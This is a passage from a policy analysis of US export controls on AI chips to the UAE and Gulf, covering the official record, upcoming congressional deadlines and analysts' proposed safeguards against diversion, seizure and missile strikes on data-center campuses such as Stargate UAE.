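Each party's position also depends on who is in office. Republicans pressed a Democratic administration about G42 in 2024, and Democrats pressed a Republican one in 2026, with both warning about China. Moolenaar is a partial exception because he called for safeguards in 2025 under a president of his own party.

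### War and regime change in the official record

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers did not change the main concern of the official documents.

| Date | Who | Main danger named | What they asked for or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | McCaul and Moolenaar | G42's ties to China, diversion | An intelligence assessment and a briefing |
| January 2025 | Commerce Department | Diversion, too much advanced AI abroad | Limits on compute, security standards |
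| May 2025 | Moolenaar | Chinese access to chips | Safeguards before more deals |
| November 2025 | Commerce Department | Diversion, remote access from China | Security measures and reports |
| July 2026 | Commerce Department | Diversion through unapproved buyers | A list of approved buyers |
| August 2026 | Warren | Conflict of interest, sensitive technology | Information about the decision |
| August 2026 | Kamlager-Dove and Meeks | Conflict of interest, diversion | Answers about the review |
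| November 2026 | Commerce Department | Remote access from China | Licences for sites that serve Chinese companies |

The July 2026 rule cites the war only as evidence of the UAE's value as a partner. It does not mention the damage to Amazon's data centers or what would happen to the approvals if the Emirati government changed. The approval for government agencies has no expiry date, so a new government would inherit it unless the US government acted.

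The July rule may still help defend the campuses. The department intended it to better equip the Emirati armed forces, and it lets the approved American companies import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their data centers. But it does not cover air defense missiles, whose export the State Department controls under separate rules. The rule could therefore slightly reduce the danger from war while increasing the danger of diversion.

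The silence on war arises partly because the Commerce Department controls exports and is not responsible for defending foreign territory. That does not explain the focus in Congress, whose committees also oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Members could ask the Pentagon whether it would defend Stargate UAE, or ask the intelligence agencies how a succession crisis in Abu Dhabi might affect G42. They could model these requests on the 2024 request for an intelligence assessment, though it covered only China.

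### Congress and the coming deadlines

By November 2026 the debate over chip exports had shifted towards Southeast Asia. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspected a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. The November rule reflected this shift by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its text came, unusually, from the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

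Congress was also considering a bipartisan bill to tighten controls on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In mid-November, it was expected to pass within weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed it, arguing that the existing rules were sufficient and the problem was enforcement. A stricter law on China would affect the Gulf mainly by making chips there more valuable to smugglers and to Chinese companies that want to rent compute.

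On 3 December Lutnick agreed to testify before Congress about how Nvidia technology had reached China despite the controls, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026). Members could also use the hearing to ask about the UAE, as Warren had wanted in July.

The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, and its newly elected members have made no known statements about the Gulf campuses. Just Security had predicted that scrutiny of the Emirati deals would probably intensify if control of Congress changed, and warned that the July rule could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington.

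The new members will soon face three deadlines. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February to get a licence. G42's approval expires on 6 April unless the Commerce Department extends it. Before then, the department must decide what makes G42 an American company, which gives Congress a chance to ask for the security conditions that ended with the licences.

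## Which safeguards do analysts propose, and what would each prevent?

The security conditions that lapsed with the July 2026 rule were only some of the protections analysts had recommended. Proposals from 2025 mostly concern how many chips should go to the Gulf, who should run them and how much the US government should be able to check. Since the Iranian strikes, discussion has turned to physical protection, and the UAE is redesigning its largest campus with that in mind.

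### Limits on the number of chips

The simplest way to limit a loss is to send fewer chips. When the Gulf deals became public in May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered benchmarks for judging whether a deal was too large. The larger benchmarks are measured in H100-equivalents.

| Chips allowed | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands over two to three years | A manageable risk |
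| 320,000 for one company by 2027, the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | About a year behind the frontier of AI |
| More than about 400,000 for Saudi or Emirati companies over two years | On track to build data centers at the frontier |
| More than 1 million for one company by 2027 | Possibly enough for the world's largest training cluster |

The lowest level is manageable only if the main aim is to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States, because tens of thousands of chips are still enough to model nuclear weapons or analyse intelligence. El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American national laboratory, runs nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought a stricter limit would be impractical because customers around the world can already rent that much computing power remotely.

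A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive over time. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, 50,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 400,000 at the start. The leading companies would have more capable models by then, so the limit might still preserve the American lead. But it would not stop a host from training a model with abilities that looked dangerous when the two governments made the deal.

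A limit reduces the possible loss from all four triggers because there are fewer chips on site to seize or bomb. It does not make any of the triggers less likely, and it works only if someone keeps count of the chips. Because sites can grow in small steps, Chavez recommends that officials periodically reassess the total and add safeguards if necessary.

Officials would also have to decide whose chips count toward the 400,000 threshold, which applies to chips that Saudi and Emirati companies hold. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it would hold about five times that number once the full gigawatt is built, even though OpenAI and Oracle would run them.

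### Several owners and American operators

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred dividing the chips among several competing companies, because a single state-backed company could more easily use them all to build a frontier model. A government might still pool the chips, so they also wanted a limit on the total.

The two authors suggested that if a few companies were to receive most of the chips, those companies should become subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them. US officials could then hold an American company responsible if chips went missing or someone used them to spy on Americans. The US government now wants something similar from G42, which has to become an American company by April 2027 to keep its licence-free access.

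Having American companies run the campuses protects best against diversion, though Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that cloud companies see only part of what their customers do. It also makes seizure less attractive, because the host would lose the engineers who know how to run the cluster. But this safeguard depends on those engineers staying. A hostile new government could expel them, and their employer might evacuate them in a war.

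### Keeping the most advanced models elsewhere

Egan wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the training of the most advanced models for themselves and to provide other partners with less powerful compute. The Gulf states could then run useful AI services, but a government that seized a campus would not get a cluster able to train the next leading model.

A ban on training would still leave a model's weights exposed at any campus that serves the model. The US government could keep the newest models out of the Gulf, but campuses there would then be much less useful to customers.

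War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in secure enclaves, areas of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the operator releases the key only after the hardware proves that it is genuine and running approved software, a check called attestation. The system also logs every access for US auditors to review. According to Chavez, Microsoft has considered a related design for its work with G42. This "vault-within-a-vault" would physically and digitally separate the chips and weights from the rest of the data center.

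If soldiers took over the building, an operator in the United States could withhold the keys that decrypt the model weights. The host would have chips that could run other models, but no readable copy of the weights. This protection could still work after a coup because it doesn't need the host government's cooperation. But whoever holds the hardware has plenty of time to attack it, and researchers have broken several commercial enclaves after getting physical access to the machines.

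### Inspections and limits on remote access

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted companies that receive many chips to report regularly on where the chips are and how they protect them. The companies would need US permission to pass chips on, and would have to remove Chinese equipment and cut financial ties with Chinese investors. Large data centers would also follow the National Security Agency's cybersecurity guidance.

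Some analysts propose limits that would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely or using the chips for military or intelligence work. Other Chinese customers could keep their access, which would keep them dependent on foreign cloud services. The US rule of November 2026 is not a full ban either, but it sets its limit mainly by the amount of compute rather than by how the compute is used.

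Chavez recommends several layers of oversight. An agreement between the two governments would set the outer limits, such as where data centers can be built and how much compute they can contain. Large or risky data centers would need Validated End-User status, an existing form of advance approval that gives the US government rights to audit and inspect them. Contracts between companies would govern daily operations. Chavez's example is the Microsoft–G42 agreement, which set up a joint committee to review compliance every quarter.

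When Chavez wrote in October 2025, no Gulf company appeared to have Validated End-User status, and no US agency was responsible for monitoring how people used American AI technology abroad. Chavez proposed stationing AI specialists at important embassies to do some of this monitoring. A War on the Rocks article proposes automating part of it by requiring exported chips to report their location and activity.

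Inspections are most useful against diversion, and they could give early warning that a host was moving closer to China. They might also reveal preparations for a seizure, but they could not prevent one. A new government could refuse visas to the inspectors and stop the chips from reporting by disconnecting them from the internet.

### The threat to withhold future chips

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advised Washington not to sign a deal unless the United States would keep the power to cut off supplies and the information to know when to do so. They considered the threat to refuse future licences the strongest way to enforce a deal. In May 2025, they thought American leverage was probably as great as it would be for years.

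War on the Rocks proposes automatic penalties. If a banned supplier or person gained access to a site, the contract would reduce the site's compute allowance and restrict sensitive features until someone verified a fix. Officials would then find it harder to overlook violations by a useful ally. But a minor breach could set off a diplomatic dispute before anyone had decided whether it was worth one.

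A Lawfare analysis proposes using the supply of chips to discourage the Gulf states from turning towards China. To keep receiving chips, they would have to limit their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies. In 2024, Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm took part in a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Gulf governments would also have to replace Chinese cloud services in important areas. When the analysis was published, TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, still relied on cloud services from the Chinese company Tencent.

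Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list further demands Washington could make, including an end to joint military exercises with China and the verifiable cancellation of any suspected Chinese military facilities in the UAE. Each demand makes hedging riskier for the host, but Washington has only one supply of chips to withhold. If it attaches too many conditions, it will have to decide which violations justify a cutoff, and the host may expect it to tolerate the rest.

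The threat works only on a host that wants more chips, so a new government fighting for survival might ignore it, and it has no effect on Iran.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that the host country agrees to treat as subject to another country's law. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important government data there under protections similar to an embassy's. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow foreign governments and companies to set up comparable sites in the kingdom.

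An agreement of this kind for an American campus could bar Emirati officials from entering the building or demanding data from the operator. Chavez similarly recommends that agreements define who has legal jurisdiction over the infrastructure, data and operations. He warns that without a clear legal basis, the host's sovereignty over the buildings may override American influence.

A data embassy would mainly prevent the kind of legal pressure that Brookings describes. It could also make a seizure a breach of international law, even under a new government, because treaties bind states rather than particular rulers. But a government can break a treaty. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, after Iran's revolution, despite its full diplomatic protection, and the new authorities backed them. Legal status also would not stop a missile attack by another country.

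### Building in allied democracies instead

Egan recommends that the United States work with Australia and the United Kingdom on the most advanced AI through AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. Data centers in the two partner countries could ease the US shortage of power and building sites. They would add to cooperation with the Gulf rather than replace it.

Putting the campuses in Britain or Australia would do more than any other proposal to reduce all four triggers at once. Both countries change governments through elections and have long-standing military alliances with the United States. Their courts and intelligence agencies would still have power over the sites, but an American company would have much less reason to fear confiscation.

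The main drawback of building elsewhere is delay. In the Carnegie model, a data center takes a year longer to build in the United Kingdom than in the UAE in peacetime, but that difference disappears in the long-war scenario.

Egan also suggests reducing other countries' demand for chips. If they had good access to AI services, fewer would feel they needed their own frontier data centers. Privacy technology could help by letting governments use foreign systems without exposing their data.

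### Spare capacity and underground buildings

In May 2026 Soliman recommended spreading gigawatt-scale capacity over several sites, with spare power and cooling so that a damaged site could keep running. He also wanted architects to include physical and digital protection from the start, because it is harder to add later.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), which is mainly about US data centers, describes the most complete form of backup, a fully fault-tolerant system with two of everything, including the AI hardware. For Stargate UAE, that would mean a second $30 billion cluster.

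Duplicating only the power and cooling would be much cheaper. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the building cost in the Carnegie model, so everything else at Stargate UAE might cost around $6 billion. A second set of generators and chillers would cost less than that. This backup equipment could keep the site running if a strike cut the power, but it would not replace chips that a missile had destroyed.

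War on the Rocks recommends automatically switching work to data centers in allied countries when a Gulf site fails. This would protect customers, though not the campus, after either a missile strike or a seizure. It works only if the backup data centers have spare chips.

Building underground protects the chips but not the whole system. A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, which has to escape at the surface, so some cooling equipment remains exposed. The site also needs power lines and data cables. An attacker who could not reach the chips might still shut the data center down, but the owner could repair it without replacing the most expensive equipment.

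### Soliman's two options for air defense

Soliman describes two ways for the Gulf states to defend data centers, and they could use both. One is to give each large cluster its own defenses, such as interceptor missiles, guns and possibly lasers. Builders would also surround the sites with earth banks and clear nearby terrain that could hide incoming weapons. The cost of each campus would then include its defense.

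The alternative is to rely on the national system that protects cities, power stations and military bases, without giving data centers special priority. Soliman thinks this could be more expensive, because defending a whole country is harder than defending a few points. It could also be riskier if the system had gaps. But a Gulf state has to defend its cities anyway, so the extra cost of including a data center could be small.

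The better choice depends partly on the size of the site. Soliman asks whether a 50-megawatt site that serves local businesses deserves the same protection as a 5-gigawatt campus that trains advanced models. Dedicated defenses make the most sense for the large campus, where one interceptor battery can protect equipment worth tens of billions of dollars.

Soliman also recommends agreements, with the United States or among the Gulf states, that would give data centers the same priority as energy facilities. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework currently defines what the US government must do to protect American-linked data centers abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts them. OpenAI and Oracle therefore cannot assume that American forces would defend Stargate UAE.

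### How the UAE is revising the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its neighbours. Reuters described the likely changes on 11 September, citing six people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of the six said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus.

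Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, would stay near Al Dhafra Air Base, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts would probably go to several locations. Officials were considering building some data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat, except for mountain ranges in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. But Ras Al Khaimah is much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders there would have less warning of an attack.

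Three people told Reuters that the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another expected it to include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The UAE therefore seems to be following much of Soliman's advice, including on dedicated air defenses. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

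G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This does not rule out a major redesign of the later phases. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

Later reports add little. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, noted that Dubai's planned new airport may also have underground sections, so the rethink extends beyond AI. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 still described a 10-square-mile campus. This is weak evidence against the redesign, because the company may not have updated its description. In early November, Lee reported that OpenAI had signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, so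 the planned changes do not seem to have deterred it. No revised master plan was public by early December.

Dispersal will do little to protect the campus in its first years. Until the other sites open, all of the project's compute will be at Stargate UAE, which Iran has already named as a target.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Dispersal makes the UAE less likely to lose everything at once, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose each site has a 5% chance per year of being disabled by a strike, and the strikes are independent. Strikes would then disable an average of 5% of total capacity each year, however many sites it was split across, but the chance of losing every site in the same year would fall with each added site.

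| | One 5-gigawatt site | Five 1-gigawatt sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one site | 5% | 23% |
| Chance of losing all 5 gigawatts | 5% | Less than one in a million |
| Average yearly loss | 0.25 gigawatts | 0.25 gigawatts |

A design that protects chips from Iran could make it easier to divert them to China. Splitting a campus into five smaller sites might make each a less tempting target, but the UAE would have to divide its interceptors among them, and Iran could choose the one with the weakest defenses. Each site would also need its own guards, and inspectors would have more places to check. Underground sites would be even harder to monitor because satellite images would reveal less about their size and progress.

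Dependence on American chips gives the host a strong reason not to seize a campus, but also a reason to look for another supplier in case Washington cuts it off. Automatic penalties and keys that an operator holds in the United States add to the incentive to find another supplier, because they let Americans disable services the host relies on. Egan warns that too many restrictions could alienate partners and encourage them to develop alternatives to American technology.

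Strict oversight can have the same effect before any dispute occurs. War on the Rocks argues that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety added reviews and paperwork for foreign customers of American clouds. Huawei already had data centers in Riyadh and could offer Saudi buyers a simpler purchase. War on the Rocks found no documented wave of customers switching to Huawei, but suggests that the company's offer gave buyers more bargaining power and made them more willing to use several suppliers.

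The July 2026 rule rewarded an ally by ending the licence requirement for G42 and other approved buyers, but it also weakened a safeguard, because the threat to refuse future licences became much harder to carry out.

American ownership and operation help prevent diversion, but they may attract Iranian attacks. The American Security Project warns that if American-linked data centers keep being targeted, other countries may prefer Chinese companies, a shift the American presence was supposed to prevent.

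### Which safeguards would survive a change of government?

The last column of the table covers what would happen to each safeguard after a coup or a succession crisis, since none is designed to prevent one. The ratings are judgements based on how the safeguards work, because nobody has tested them in a seizure or a change of government.

| Safeguard | Seizure | Turn towards China | Regional war | Would it still work under a hostile new government? |
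|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip numbers | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Yes, for chips not yet delivered |
| Chips divided among companies | Makes pooling harder | Little effect | Little effect | Partly |
| American operators | Make the site harder to use | Help detect diversion | May attract attacks | Only while staff can stay |
| Most advanced models kept elsewhere | Protects the weights | Protects the weights | Reduces the loss | Yes |
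| Secure enclaves with keys held abroad | Protect the weights, not the chips | Protect the weights | No effect | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware |
| Reports and inspections | May give warning | Help detect diversion | No effect | Only with its consent |
| Threat to withhold future chips | Deters | Deters, but encourages hedging | No effect | Only if it wants more chips |
| Data embassy | Makes it illegal | Limits legal demands for data | No effect | On paper |
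| Sites in allied democracies | Avoid most of the risk | Avoid most of the risk | Avoid a Gulf war | Yes, because the sites are elsewhere |
| Backup compute in allied countries | Keeps services running | Keeps services running | Keeps services running | Yes |
| Dispersal within the UAE | Makes pooling harder | Makes inspection harder | Limits the loss from one strike | Partly |
| Underground sites, spare power and cooling | No effect | Underground sites are harder to monitor | Reduce the damage | Yes, but they would protect the site for the new government |
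| Air defense | No effect | No effect | Reduces the number of hits | Yes, but under the new government's command |
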